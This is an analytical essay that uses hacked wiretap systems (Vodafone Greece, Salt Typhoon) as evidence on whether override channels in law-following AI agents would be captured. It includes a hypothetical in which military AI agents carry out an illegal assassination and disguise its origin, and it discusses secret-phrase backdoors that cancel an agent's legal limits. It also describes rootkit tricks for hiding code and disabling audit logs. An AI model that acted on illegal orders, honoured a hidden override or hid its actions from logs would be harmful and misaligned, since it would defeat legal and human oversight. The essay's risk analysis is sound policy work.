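# Hacked wiretap systems as evidence on whether AI override channels would be stolen

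## Wiretap systems, law-following AI agents and the question that links them

In lawful interception, a carrier (a company that runs a phone or internet network) copies a customer's calls, messages or internet traffic and gives the copy to the police or an intelligence agency under a legal order. Many countries require carriers to keep the means to do this ready at all times. The equipment and software that do the copying are called a lawful intercept system. This is one kind of sanctioned access channel, a built-in way past a system's normal protections that only authorised parties are meant to use.

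Intruders took over the wiretap functions of Vodafone Greece in 2004–05. In 2024, news outlets reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into American carriers. The group may have targeted the systems that give investigators court-approved access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025).

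Both cases may bear on a newer proposal from some legal scholars that AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) should refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. A government or an AI company might accept that and still want an override channel, a privileged way to suspend the refusal. The worry is that somebody would capture it. Capture here means that someone uses a sanctioned access channel, or the secrets it holds, without any right to it or for a purpose nobody authorised. This includes both a spy who enters a wiretap system with a stolen password and a police officer who uses the system to listen to his ex-wife.

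### From court order to copied call

Suppose detectives want to listen to a suspect's mobile phone. They apply to a judge, who signs an order covering that phone number for a limited time. In some situations, such as emergencies, another legal authority can replace the order. The detectives serve the order on the carrier, and a carrier employee checks it and enters the number into the intercept system. From then on, whenever the phone makes or receives a call, the carrier's equipment copies the conversation as it happens and sends the copy to the agency. The call goes through as usual, and the suspect should notice nothing.

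The agency receives both content (the words spoken or typed) and call data (which number contacted which, and when). The carrier has to supply the call data in a way that lets the agency match it to the right conversation.

A wiretap system has to be able to copy any customer's calls, because nobody knows in advance whose number the next order will cover. It also has to keep a target list of the numbers under surveillance, at least while the orders run. An intruder could want that list for its own sake. A foreign intelligence service, for example, might care more about learning which of its own officers the FBI is listening to than about hearing another politician's calls.

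### What CALEA requires

In the United States the duty to build all this in comes from the U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), known as CALEA. Once the government has a court order or other lawful authorisation, a carrier must be able to do the following:

- isolate one subscriber's communications from everybody else's and let the government intercept them as they happen;
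- give the government the call data that is reasonably available to the carrier;
- deliver both in a format that the government can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises;
- do this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of communications outside the order and the secrecy of the surveillance itself.

The law also requires carriers to have capacity for the number of simultaneous intercepts that the attorney general estimates agencies may need. Manufacturers must offer the necessary features at a reasonable charge, so the equipment carriers buy tends to come with the capability built in. Police may not dictate a particular design, and a carrier that follows an accepted industry standard counts as compliant. A carrier has to decrypt a message only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

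People disagreed for years about which companies count as carriers. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) identified "telecommunications carrier" as one of two definitions that had caused much dispute. In 2005, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, had extended the term to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary phone network.

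CALEA's security duty, set out in section 105, is narrow and deals with activation. An intercept inside a carrier's switching premises, where its equipment routes calls, may start only with lawful authorisation and the "affirmative intervention" of an individual officer or employee of the carrier. Neither the government nor the carrier is therefore supposed to be able to switch on a tap alone. Regulations also require each carrier to file a security plan, which, according to an FCC checklist, names the senior person responsible and a contact whom agencies can reach at any hour. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control*, a carrier that discovers a compromised intercept must report it to the affected law enforcement agencies.

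The FCC has ruled both ways within a year on whether the duty extends to the rest of the network. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon disclosures, it ruled that section 105 obliges carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception, and that they would be unlikely to do so without basics such as multifactor login and changed default passwords across the whole company. It reasoned that attackers can reach even a well-protected switch by getting in through an office system or a supplier and moving across the network. In November 2025, under new leadership, the commission withdrew the ruling. *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (FCC, 2025), the order withdrawing it, rests mainly on the words "within its switching premises" and on a reading of interception as capturing communications in real time, which excludes stored data. The commission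 also called the ruling too vague to be useful and preferred voluntary commitments from carriers.

The order may well be right about the statute, but its legal objections don't answer the engineering point. A rule about who may use an access mechanism does little against an intruder who controls the machine it runs on.

European practice is broadly similar. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute specifies how a carrier hands intercepted traffic to an agency, with separate interfaces for administrative information, call data and content. National law determines who may order a tap.

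### The proposal for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, considers AI agents that can do anything at a computer that a human expert can. Such an agent works for a principal, the person or body it acts for, and its developer has to decide what it will do when the principal wants something illegal. One option is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only to the extent that getting caught breaking it would hurt the principal. The article argues instead for a law-following AI, which is loyal to its principal but refuses to break the law in the principal's service.

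The earlier web version of *Law-Following AI* (2025) gives an example set in 2032. A president is losing a re-election race to a senator, but polls well against the senator's running mate. She uses an AI adviser to secretly order a team of military AI agents that specialise in sensitive cyber operations to assassinate the senator. Law-following agents would have refused, but these agents look up the campaign's travel plans, take control of its self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan, killing everyone on board. They also imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide the attack's origin.

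The example shows why O'Keefe and colleagues care most about government. A president who gave that order to human soldiers would need their cooperation, and they would have a legal duty to refuse and good reason to fear prison if they obeyed. Nobody can imprison an AI agent, and lawsuits after the fact are weak against governments because various immunities protect the state and its officials. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the safeguard in place beforehand, through tests that an agent must pass before it takes up certain government work. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter piece by O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), suggests that Congress could make this a condition of agencies' funding for AI agents.

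Their claim is fairly modest. They put far more weight on central criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law than on jaywalking, and they do not insist that agents obey every law perfectly. They are unsure when, if at all, the requirement should apply to private users.

### Why someone might want to suspend the refusal

The most obvious reason is that an agent can be wrong about the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe an autonomous weapon that mistakenly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the allied soldiers who depend on it. A commander in that position has no time to argue with the weapon or wait for a new version.

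There is also disagreement about who decides what the law means. The US president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, though in practice the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel mostly exercises this power. If that office declares an operation lawful and an agent concludes otherwise, officials may feel that the agent has taken over their job. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open question whether a law-following requirement would intrude on this presidential power. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it would not, but want the case to be conclusive. Many of the legal rules that bind the executive never come before a court, so there may be no neutral party to settle the matter.

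Police and intelligence agencies might want an override for a different reason. Officers with a warrant may search a home or hack a device, which would be a crime for anyone else. An AI agent with a strong aversion to hacking might refuse even when a judge has approved it, and an agency might find an override more dependable than hoping the agent reads the warrant correctly. A developer might also want one, for example to correct a mistaken refusal quickly across thousands of deployed agents, or to let its agents disobey the laws of a dictatorship. The web version of the article raises the worry that strict law-following would make AI a tool of repression under such a government.

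These reasons aren't silly, but several of them call for an agent that understands the law better rather than an override. If a statute or warrant permits an act, a competent law-following agent can carry it out with its constraints in force. An override matters only when the agent would still refuse. It lets a lawful operation go ahead if the agent is mistaken, but makes the agent a henchman if the refusal was right. The same override works in both cases, and whoever controls it will usually say that the agent is mistaken.

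O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose such a channel. They do leave room for exceptions. One of their sample rules would ban the knowing possession of agents that lack the law-following design, apart from some listed circumstances, and they leave the list blank. That would permit some people to own a different kind of agent. It would not put a switch inside a law-following one. They also expect law-following agents to break the law occasionally, but there they mean the agent's own judgement under legal uncertainty, with no outsider suspending anything. (The web version says that agents should be allowed to run some legal risk; the published article says only that the authors are open to it.)

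O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan mention an override only as a threat. They ask how anyone could be sure that an agent has no "backdoor" that lets a user cancel its legal constraints by entering a secret phrase. The full article raises a related concern about concentrated power. If a single district judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law, pressure on that judge would grow with the stakes, so the article suggests sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country. The override channel examined here is something others might add to the proposal, so objections to it don't apply to law-following AI itself.

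### The argument to be tested

The case against an override channel, as drawn from the wiretap record, can be set out like this:

1. Outsiders captured wiretap channels.
2. Building those channels in raised the risk.
3. Ordinary safeguards would not have been enough to prevent the captures.
4. Capture happens often enough to matter.
5. Override channels in AI agents are similar to wiretap channels in the relevant respects.

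Therefore, somebody would probably capture AI override channels too.

Premise 1 is a matter of history, though exactly what the intruders reached is less clear in one case than in the other. Premise 2 is about marginal risk, the expected harm with the channel minus the expected harm without it. Someone who already controls a carrier's network might be able to copy calls without using the wiretap system. If so, the breaches are evidence that phone networks are insecure, but only weak evidence that building in access is dangerous.

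Premise 3 is meant to answer the objection that the carriers were simply careless. The objection has some initial force, since the FCC attributes the Salt Typhoon intrusions to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. If routine maintenance would have kept the intruders out, the lesson might be to build override channels well rather than to avoid building them.

The word "probably" in the conclusion depends on premise 4. Two famous breaches are not enough to justify it, because a great many carriers have run intercept systems for decades. Justifying it would require at least a rough annual capture rate, meaning the chance that a given channel is captured in a given year. That estimate would have to account for captures that nobody has discovered or made public.

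Premise 5 extends the argument from telephones to AI and is probably the source of most of the disagreement. A wiretap copies information, whereas an override changes what an agent is willing to do. That could make a captured override much more harmful, easier to notice, or both. Judging the premise also requires knowing how the override is designed, since it might be anything from a secret phrase to a procedure requiring several officials' approval, and these would fail in different ways.

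## How the wiretap functions at Vodafone Greece were taken over

In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, somebody began tapping the mobile phones of the Greek prime minister and about a hundred other people. They used wiretap software that Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, had installed in its exchanges but never officially used. The taps ran for about seven months.

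Much more is known about how the takeover was done than about who did it. In *The Athens Affair* (2007), the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the method from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee, which they obtained through a freedom of information request.

### A wiretap function without its records

Vodafone's exchanges were AXE models made by the Swedish company Ericsson. An exchange is a large computer that connects one phone to another. The handset encrypts a call for the radio link to the nearest base station, but the call then crosses the carrier's network unencrypted. Someone who controls the exchange can therefore copy the conversation without breaking any encryption or going near either phone.

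Ericsson divides lawful interception between two pieces of software:

- The remote-control equipment subsystem (RES) sits in the exchange. It copies the calls and sends the copies down a line that the police use.
- The interception management system (IMS) is the part that the carrier's staff see. They enter each order in a dialog box, and IMS records the request and starts the tap.

IMS keeps a list of requested taps, and RES keeps a separate list of running taps. A phone number that appears in RES but not in IMS is a good sign of an illegal tap, and carriers can run an audit for such mismatches.

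Vodafone had RES but not IMS, which was an optional extra it hadn't bought. RES came with a new release of the AXE software, which Vodafone's technicians installed on the exchanges in early 2003. A letter from Ericsson accompanying the upgrade mentioned that RES was included, so Vodafone could have known about it. Greece had no procedure in force for using the function at the time. The presidential decree that established one took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the illegal software removed.

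The exchanges therefore contained a dormant function, meaning one that was installed but not in official use. It could copy any customer's calls, but it had no authorised users and there was no list of approved taps to check it against. With no wiretap console whose password they could steal, the intruders had the harder job of writing software that operated RES directly. But once they had done so, there was no employee managing lawful taps who might have noticed the extra ones.

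### Patching a live exchange

Exchanges have to run for years without a restart, because a restart would cut off calls, including emergency calls. Ericsson therefore lets technicians change the software while it is running. The release Vodafone used in 2004 had about 1,760 blocks of code, each with a small "correction area" reserved for patches.

Suppose a block contains the instruction "if X happens, do Y", and Ericsson wants the exchange to do Z instead. The patch replaces that instruction with "if X happens, go to location L in the correction area". The code for Z is at location L, so the exchange now does Z whenever X happens.

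The intruders used the same mechanism. Ericsson officials told the parliamentary committee that the rogue software consisted of patches to 29 blocks. When investigators translated it back into PLEX, Ericsson's specialised language for AXE software, it came to about 6,500 lines.

For each call to or from a tapped phone, the patched exchange set up the same kind of connection as in a lawful wiretap, but sent the copy to a prepaid mobile phone instead of to the police. There were 14 of these "shadow" phones, and whoever held them could listen in or record. The rogue software also texted them the tapped phone's location and other details of the call.

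The full version of Ericsson's software would have entered each tapped number in an official register inside the exchange. The rogue software kept the numbers in two areas of its own memory, which the rest of the exchange had no record of. Vodafone's technicians could still have stumbled on the software during routine work, and the intruders seem to have thought about most of the ways this might happen:

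- A technician could have asked the exchange to list its active blocks. The intruders apparently changed the listing commands so that they left out the blocks related to interception.
- Before an upgrade, technicians normally verify that nobody has altered the existing code. They do this by printing checksums, short codes calculated from the contents of each block. The blocks appeared unaltered. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the rogue software falsified the checksums, but they don't know for certain.
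- The exchange logged the commands that administrators typed, and it raised an alarm if anyone switched the log off. The intruders altered the routine that reads these commands. After that, an innocuous command followed by six spaces disabled both the log and the alarm, and let the person typing use the wiretap commands.

They also added a username and password of their own. The six spaces closely resemble the secret phrase that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan worry about in AI agents. Anyone who knew the trick could suspend the exchange's record-keeping with what looked on screen like an ordinary command.

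A rootkit is software that alters an operating system and hides its own presence. As far as Prevelakis and Spinellis knew, nobody had observed one before on a special-purpose machine such as a phone exchange.

There is good evidence that the intruders used RES. According to *A Death in Athens* (2015), an investigation for The Intercept led by James Bamford, Ericsson wrote an internal incident report within days of the discovery. The report concluded that the patches were designed to bring in RES functions invisibly. Ericsson had an obvious interest in saying that the rogue code wasn't its own, but no obvious reason to say that its wiretap feature had made the tapping possible. Its managing director for Greece, Bill Zikou, gave the parliamentary committee much the same account.

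Spinellis's note *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* mentions that the security researcher Matt Blaze took the case as evidence that interception interfaces become attractive targets for abuse, and that Steven Bellovin made the same point. The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether intruders with these skills could have tapped the phones without RES.

### Targets and dates

Vodafone Greece's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, gave the government a list of the tapped numbers. They included those of:

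- the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and his wife;
- the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice;
- the mayor of Athens and Greece's European commissioner;
- senior staff at the ministries of defence, foreign affairs, public order and merchant marine;
- people at the navy general staff and in the governing New Democracy party;
- peace activists, anti-globalisation activists and members of civil rights organisations;
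- a Greek-American employee of the US embassy.

There were also journalists among the targets. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* puts the total at 106 users.

Nobody has found any recordings, so it's unclear how much the intruders heard. The data recovered from the exchanges record who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. With 14 shadow phones for about a hundred targets, the intruders could presumably follow only some of the calls at any one time.

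Prevelakis and Spinellis give a detailed timeline up to the discovery:

- **6–9 June 2004:** Someone sets up the first five shadow phones.
- **4 August:** Someone registers the other nine.
- **4–10 August:** The intruders install the rogue software in three exchanges.
- **9–11 August:** They enter the numbers to be tapped. The Olympics open on 13 August.
- **27–29 October:** They install the software in a fourth exchange, but do not use it for monitoring.
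- **24 January 2005:** The fourth exchange starts to log errors. Around the same time, the intruders set up two test numbers there.
- **11 February:** Vodafone upgrades one of the first three exchanges to a newer release, which happens to destroy the rogue code in it.

Other accounts give different durations. When the minister of public order made the affair public in February 2006, he said the tapping had been going on since June 2004. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017) repeats that date in its summary of his statement. The digital rights group EDRi put the duration at almost a year, and the trade-press report *Vodafone Greece fined Eur76m over tapping scandal* puts it at more than a year.

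The preparations probably began in June. The first shadow phones existed by then, but they could not have received copied calls because the exchanges didn't yet contain the rogue software. The August date is more credible because investigators could check it against old copies of the exchanges' memory. Almost exactly seven months passed between the entry of the first numbers on 9 August and the removal of the software on 8 March.

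The wiretapping may have been briefly interrupted. According to The Intercept, the Greek communications privacy authority (ADAE) found that somebody removed part of the software on 28 September 2004, after the Paralympics, and that new software was installed less than a week later. The published timeline includes neither event.

### How Ericsson found the software

The intrusion came to light because the intruders updated their software on 24 January 2005. The new version interfered with the forwarding of text messages. Messages from another operator's customers went undelivered, which triggered an automatic failure report. Vodafone took this for an unusual but fairly innocent fault and asked Ericsson to look into it.

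The rogue software was well hidden from anyone typing commands into the running exchange, but much less so from someone studying a copy of the exchange's memory on another machine. AXE exchanges save such copies at regular intervals, mostly to help with recovery after a failure. Ericsson's investigators started with these copies and found the two areas of memory containing the tapped numbers. They then found the program, reconstructed an approximation of its source code and ran it in a simulation to see what it did. They used earlier copies to work out when the taps had been active and which numbers the intruders had tapped.

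This took more than five weeks, during which the tapping could continue. On 4 March 2005 Ericsson told Vodafone that its exchanges contained unauthorised software. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on 7 March, and Koronias ordered its removal the next day. On 10 March he told the minister of public order and the director of the prime minister's political office. The public learned of the affair almost eleven months later.

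### Lost evidence

The removal is the most criticised decision in the case. While the taps were running, they sent copies of calls to the shadow phones, so police could have used the phone network to locate those phones and perhaps catch the people holding them. Once the taps stopped, the holders had good reason to switch the phones off. The head of the Greek intelligence service told investigators that Vodafone's decision "meant our hands were tied", according to The Intercept.

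Koronias said in a newspaper interview that the company had to react immediately. This defence has some merit, because leaving the software running would have meant knowingly letting strangers keep listening to the prime minister. But that decision belonged to the government and the police, who heard about the software only after the company had removed it.

The usual story may also overstate how much the removal changed. The timeline in *The Athens Affair* says the shadow phones made no further calls from 4 March, the day Ericsson alerted Vodafone and four days before the removal order. Someone may have warned the intruders early. The lack of calls may also mean very little, because the phones were mainly used to receive copied calls and the timeline entry is about calls they made.

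Investigators lost a good deal of other evidence too:

- Logs of commands on the exchanges might have shown the installation, but Vodafone kept them for only five days. Disk space was short, and it gave priority to billing records.
- In July 2005, with the investigation under way, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that staff used to reach the exchange management system. The upgrade erased the access logs. Company policy required backups, but Vodafone had kept none.
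- Vodafone destroyed the visitors' sign-in books from one exchange when their six-month retention period ran out. They covered the period of the faulty update in January.

All of this may have happened without bad intent, if Vodafone simply let routine housekeeping continue when it should have stopped it. Prevelakis and Spinellis also fault the police, who could have impounded the equipment but relied mostly on interviews and material supplied by Vodafone, apparently because they feared disrupting the phone network. Later the authorities began accusing both Vodafone and Ericsson, and the companies became less cooperative.

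### The death of Costas Tsalikidis

Costas Tsalikidis, 38, was Vodafone Greece's network planning manager, and his job included accepting new software from Ericsson on Vodafone's behalf. His mother found him hanged in his apartment on 9 March 2005, the day after the removal order. Nobody has established that he had any part in the tapping.

A prosecutor closed the first investigation in June 2006. He found no indication of a crime against Tsalikidis, although he considered the death causally linked to the wiretapping case. At the family's request, the authorities reopened the case in 2012 and exhumed the body. Two of the three coroners reported that the passage of time had left the cause of death unclear, and the third gave no opinion. Prosecutors closed the case again in 2014.

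In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated the right to life by failing to investigate Tsalikidis's death effectively. The finding concerns only the second investigation, because the court rejected the complaint about the first as filed too late. The court did not decide how he died.

A Greek prosecutor then brought murder charges against unknown perpetrators. iNFOnews reported the charges in *Greek phone executive's death in wiretap case ruled murder*, a misleading headline because a charge is not a ruling. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe body that supervises the court's judgments, closed its file in December 2020. Its resolution, *Case of Tsalikidis and Others against Greece and 1 other case* (2020), says Greece had taken the required measures but does not record how the murder inquiry ended.

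### The fines

ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million on 14 December 2006. According to The Independent, it held that Vodafone had not adequately protected its network against the intruders. EDRi gives two further grounds for the fine: obstructing the investigation and failing to report the surveillance software.

Vodafone rejected the decision and said it would contest it before the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court. It also called the investigation incomplete because ADAE had not taken account of Ericsson, the supplier of the wiretap software. This complaint has some merit, since Vodafone hadn't ordered a working interception system and Ericsson had delivered part of one anyway. But Ericsson had told Vodafone what was in the release, and Vodafone ran the exchanges. ADAE said its investigation would continue and that it had asked Ericsson to testify.

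ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million, but the outcome of the appeal is unclear, so the company may not have paid that amount. In October 2007 Greece's telecoms regulator fined Vodafone another €19.1 million for breaching privacy rules (Belic 2007, *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*).

### The case for an insider

Very few people could have written the rogue software, because it required detailed knowledge of the AXE system and of PLEX, an obscure programming language. But many current and former programmers at Intracom Telecom, a company in Athens, had the right background, because it had done a considerable part of Ericsson's AXE development for 15 years.

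One of the four exchanges was on Intracom's main site. Outside visitors had to pass through Intracom's gate and sign in with Vodafone. After Vodafone destroyed its visitors' books, investigators had only Intracom's records, which would not have shown Intracom's own staff entering the exchange. All this shows that people at Intracom had the skill and the opportunity, but it isn't evidence that any of them did it.

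It is unclear whether the intruders had help from inside Vodafone. The Register's *Greek mobile wiretap scandal unpicked* says they probably had physical access to control terminals at several exchanges. Prevelakis and Spinellis think an insider would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence of one and think the intruders could have worked remotely. A sidebar to their article gives Tsalikidis's death as the main reason for suspecting Vodafone's staff, but his death is weak evidence. They also cite a state report on the failed update of January 2005, which found that the last person to access the exchange had been issued a visitor's badge.

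It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that an insider helped. An insider's help would fit almost any theory about who was behind the operation, since even a foreign intelligence agency could have recruited one.

### The case against US intelligence

Suspicion fell on the United States early. In February 2006 Greek ministers told the press that the shadow phones had used four antennas in central Athens, each covering a radius of about two kilometres. The US embassy is in that area, but many other buildings are too, so the location alone is weak evidence of US involvement.

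The phone purchases are better evidence. According to a Greek prosecutor's report obtained by The Intercept, someone using the name "Markos Petrou" bought four prepaid phones at a shop in Piraeus, the port of Athens, on 8 June 2004. The Intercept describes all four as shadow phones, but Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015) says three were. The lower count matches the timeline in *The Athens Affair*, where three shadow phones appear on 9 June.

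The Intercept reports that someone then took the SIM card from one of the four phones and put it into a phone registered to the US embassy. Investigators traced more than 40 calls between that phone and the embassy. They also found calls to two towns in Maryland that, according to The Intercept, are home to many employees of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency.

Bamford also drew on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. They describe a team of ten NSA analysts going to Athens for the Games and mention hacking operations against Greek communications providers as part of the preparations. The passages The Intercept quotes don't mention tapping the prime minister.

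The account of what happened next comes mainly from an unnamed former senior US intelligence official. He said the Greek government secretly approved the tapping to help protect the Olympics from terrorists, on the understanding that the NSA would switch it off afterwards. According to him, the NSA did so but left the software in place, then later turned it back on and targeted top Greek officials without telling the US ambassador or the head of the CIA's Athens station. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment.

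Parts of this fit the other evidence. ADAE found that somebody removed software after the Paralympics and installed more within a week, which looks a lot like an operation that was supposed to end. The claimed change of targets is harder to check, because Prevelakis and Spinellis's timeline shows that the intruders entered numbers in August but not whose numbers they were. It is also a little odd for an American operation to have an embassy employee on its target list, though there could be many reasons for it.

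US involvement seems likely, because the link between the phones and the embassy doesn't depend on anonymous sources and is difficult to explain innocently. But the link doesn't show who wrote the software, who got it into the exchanges or who approved the operation. The evidence for a secret Greek authorisation is much weaker, because it comes from people whom The Intercept does not name.

That story matters for the first premise of the argument about override channels, that outsiders captured wiretap channels. If it's true, the intruders were invited in and then stayed on for purposes their hosts hadn't approved. If it's false, they were intruders from the beginning, perhaps with an accomplice at Vodafone. The wiretap channel was captured either way, but outsiders broke in only if the story is false.

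### The warrant for William George Basil

In February 2015 the Greek investigating magistrate Dimitris Foukas issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official on an espionage charge. Greek Reporter called the official "William B." and said that, according to Greek media, he had belonged to a CIA team in Athens. The Intercept identified him as William George Basil, a CIA officer of Greek descent.

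The published case against Basil centres on the phones. Foukas reportedly concluded that Basil had bought the four phones in Piraeus. According to the prosecutor's report of June 2015, the shop's manager was shown photographs of Basil and his wife and said that his wife was known there. The prosecutor believed she had acted on Basil's behalf. But her family had long owned a home a few miles away, so a local shopkeeper might have recognised her for ordinary reasons. A former CIA colleague told The Intercept that Basil bought so many disposable phones that people called him "the telephone man", but also that CIA officers bought such phones all the time.

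Basil did not respond to The Intercept's requests for an interview, and a cousin told the magazine that he could not have done it. He had diplomatic immunity while posted to Athens and had left Greece long before the warrant.

After the warrant, the prosecutor Maria-Sofia Vaitsi proposed that Basil stand trial for spying, according to a newspaper article excerpted in Statewatch's *GREECE*. She also asked for him and his wife to be exempted from the phone-tapping charges, and the final decision lay with a court, according to Greek Reporter. No decision on her proposal is publicly known, nor is any trial or conviction.

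## What Salt Typhoon reached in US carriers' wiretap systems

The Salt Typhoon hackers got into the wiretap systems of Verizon and AT&T and stole a list of people under surveillance. It is unknown whether they also used those systems to listen to calls. The systems held a list of targets because the carriers were running court-ordered wiretaps. At Vodafone Greece, by contrast, the wiretap function that intruders took over had no official users and no list of lawful targets.

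Much less is public about this case than about the Greek one. The Congressional Research Service noted in January 2025 that nobody had publicly disclosed the hackers' methods or exactly which systems and data they had targeted. In February 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell said that Verizon and AT&T were blocking the release of documents about the intrusions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts*. Most of what is known comes from short official statements and from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

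### Getting into the networks

American officials link Salt Typhoon to the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. In January 2025 the US government sanctioned a Chinese individual and a Chinese cybersecurity company for their alleged part in the intrusions. China denies any involvement.

The FBI acknowledged in 2025 that the intrusions had been going on since at least 2019, according to Nextgov/FCW. Earlier press accounts dated their start to 2023 or somewhat before.

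The fullest account of how the hackers got in is To Vima's *How Chinese hackers graduated from clumsy corporate thieves to military weapons*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation from January 2025. The route differed from company to company:

- The hackers exploited network devices made by the security company Fortinet that carriers had not patched, and they compromised large routers made by Cisco. They used known software flaws about which there had already been public warnings.
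- In at least one case they took over a high-level network management account that had no multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app). The account gave them access to more than 100,000 routers. A person familiar with the matter said this happened at AT&T, which declined to comment.
- They also came in through the links that carriers use to pass traffic to each other. These links often lack multifactor authentication, partly because the extra checks can slow down calls and web traffic.

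Routers direct traffic through a network, so controlling them is very useful to a spy. The Journal reported that the management account may have let the hackers copy traffic back to China and delete traces of their activity. At Verizon, the hackers apparently got data out by reconfiguring Cisco routers, according to a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2024) reprinted.

Once inside, the hackers behaved much as the carriers' own network engineers would. Sometimes they only watched the traffic, and sometimes they copied it and sent it around the world by complicated routes before it reached China. They erased security logs at some companies, and others hadn't kept adequate logs. Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity, said investigators would never know some details of the campaign's scale. Greek investigators had faced a similar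 gap because Vodafone kept its logs for only five days.

### What the hackers took

On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA (2024), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued a joint statement that remains the most authoritative summary. It lists:

- the theft of customers' call records;
- the compromise of private communications of "a limited number of individuals", mostly people in government or politics;
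- the copying of some information "that was subject to" requests made by US law enforcement under court orders.

The call records included times, phone numbers, internet addresses and unique phone identifiers. According to To Vima, the hackers obtained such records for over a million users and prioritized people who live or work around Washington.

The records probably helped the hackers choose whom to spy on more closely. Tucker (2024), in *A massive Chinese campaign just gave Beijing unprecedented access to private texts*, reported that officials believed the hackers wanted to identify each phone's owner and then spy on the calls and texts of those who interested the Chinese government.

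Salt Typhoon targeted the phones of Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of both 2024 presidential campaigns, among others. The hackers recorded some of Trump's calls by accessing the phone lines of other people whose phones he had used.

Call records can do damage even without the content of the calls. *Emerging details of Chinese hack leave US officials increasingly concerned*, a November 2024 New York Times article reprinted in West Hawaii Today, reports that the FBI told its field offices to check whether the hack had exposed informants. Informants were at risk because an agent who repeatedly calls the same person from a bureau phone creates a suspicious pattern. Officials told the Times that the hackers had not penetrated encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. In December, federal officials recommended that the public use end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to the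 carrier and therefore to anyone who has broken into it.

### Disclosure and eviction

The carriers might not have noticed the intrusion without outside help. Microsoft's researchers saw odd data on sites that Salt Typhoon used and traced it back to points on the networks of Verizon, AT&T and other companies. They alerted the companies and the government, and by the summer of 2024 a secret investigation was under way.

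The Wall Street Journal first reported on the campaign in September 2024. On 5 October, *U.S. Wiretap Systems Targeted in China-Linked Hack* (Krouse, Volz and colleagues, 2024) reported that the hackers may have obtained information from the systems used for court-authorised wiretaps, and might have had access for months or longer. The Washington Post followed within a day or so, naming Verizon, AT&T and Lumen as victims. A security official told its reporters that there was "some indication" that the hackers had targeted the lawful intercept system.

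The hackers changed their behaviour after the first press reports, which made them harder to find. According to To Vima, they were still inside the wiretap systems of both Verizon and AT&T in October, weeks after the Journal first exposed the campaign.

In late November the White House called in the heads of the big telecoms companies. Some of their equipment dated from the late 1970s or early 1980s and was too old to take modern protections. Officials warned that the necessary repairs could cause painful outages, and one participant thought the only solution was to replace whole sections of the networks.

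By January 2025 US officials believed that the hackers were out of the wiretap systems. Verizon said it had contained the incident, AT&T said it detected no activity by state hackers "at this time", and Lumen said it no longer saw any sign of them. But some of the officials investigating told the Journal that the government might never be able to say for certain that the hackers had gone.

T-Mobile seems to have fared better than AT&T and Verizon. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), the company's staff spent months in 2024 searching for suspicious activity. When they found a compromised system, cybersecurity chief Jeff Simon and three colleagues cut its cable at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington.

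T-Mobile gave its own account in a November 2026 report, which TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) summarises. The company said the hackers came in through an outside fixed-line provider's connection and impersonated a trusted router at the edge of T-Mobile's network. It said its defences stopped them at the network devices, before they could reach customers' calls or texts. This is plausible, but the report doesn't give enough technical detail for outsiders to check it.

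As of February 2026, there was no confirmation that carriers had completely removed the hackers. Senator Mark Warner of the Senate Intelligence Committee said "I believe they're still inside", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*. He added that some parts of the government disagreed but had not shown him why.

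There may also be other ways back into US networks. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a bipartisan finding that three Chinese state carriers still had equipment and network links in the United States despite official efforts to push them out. Their connection to Salt Typhoon looks fairly weak. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the firms' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, but internet traffic crosses many networks, so this doesn't show that the firm helped the hackers.

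### How many carriers and how many people

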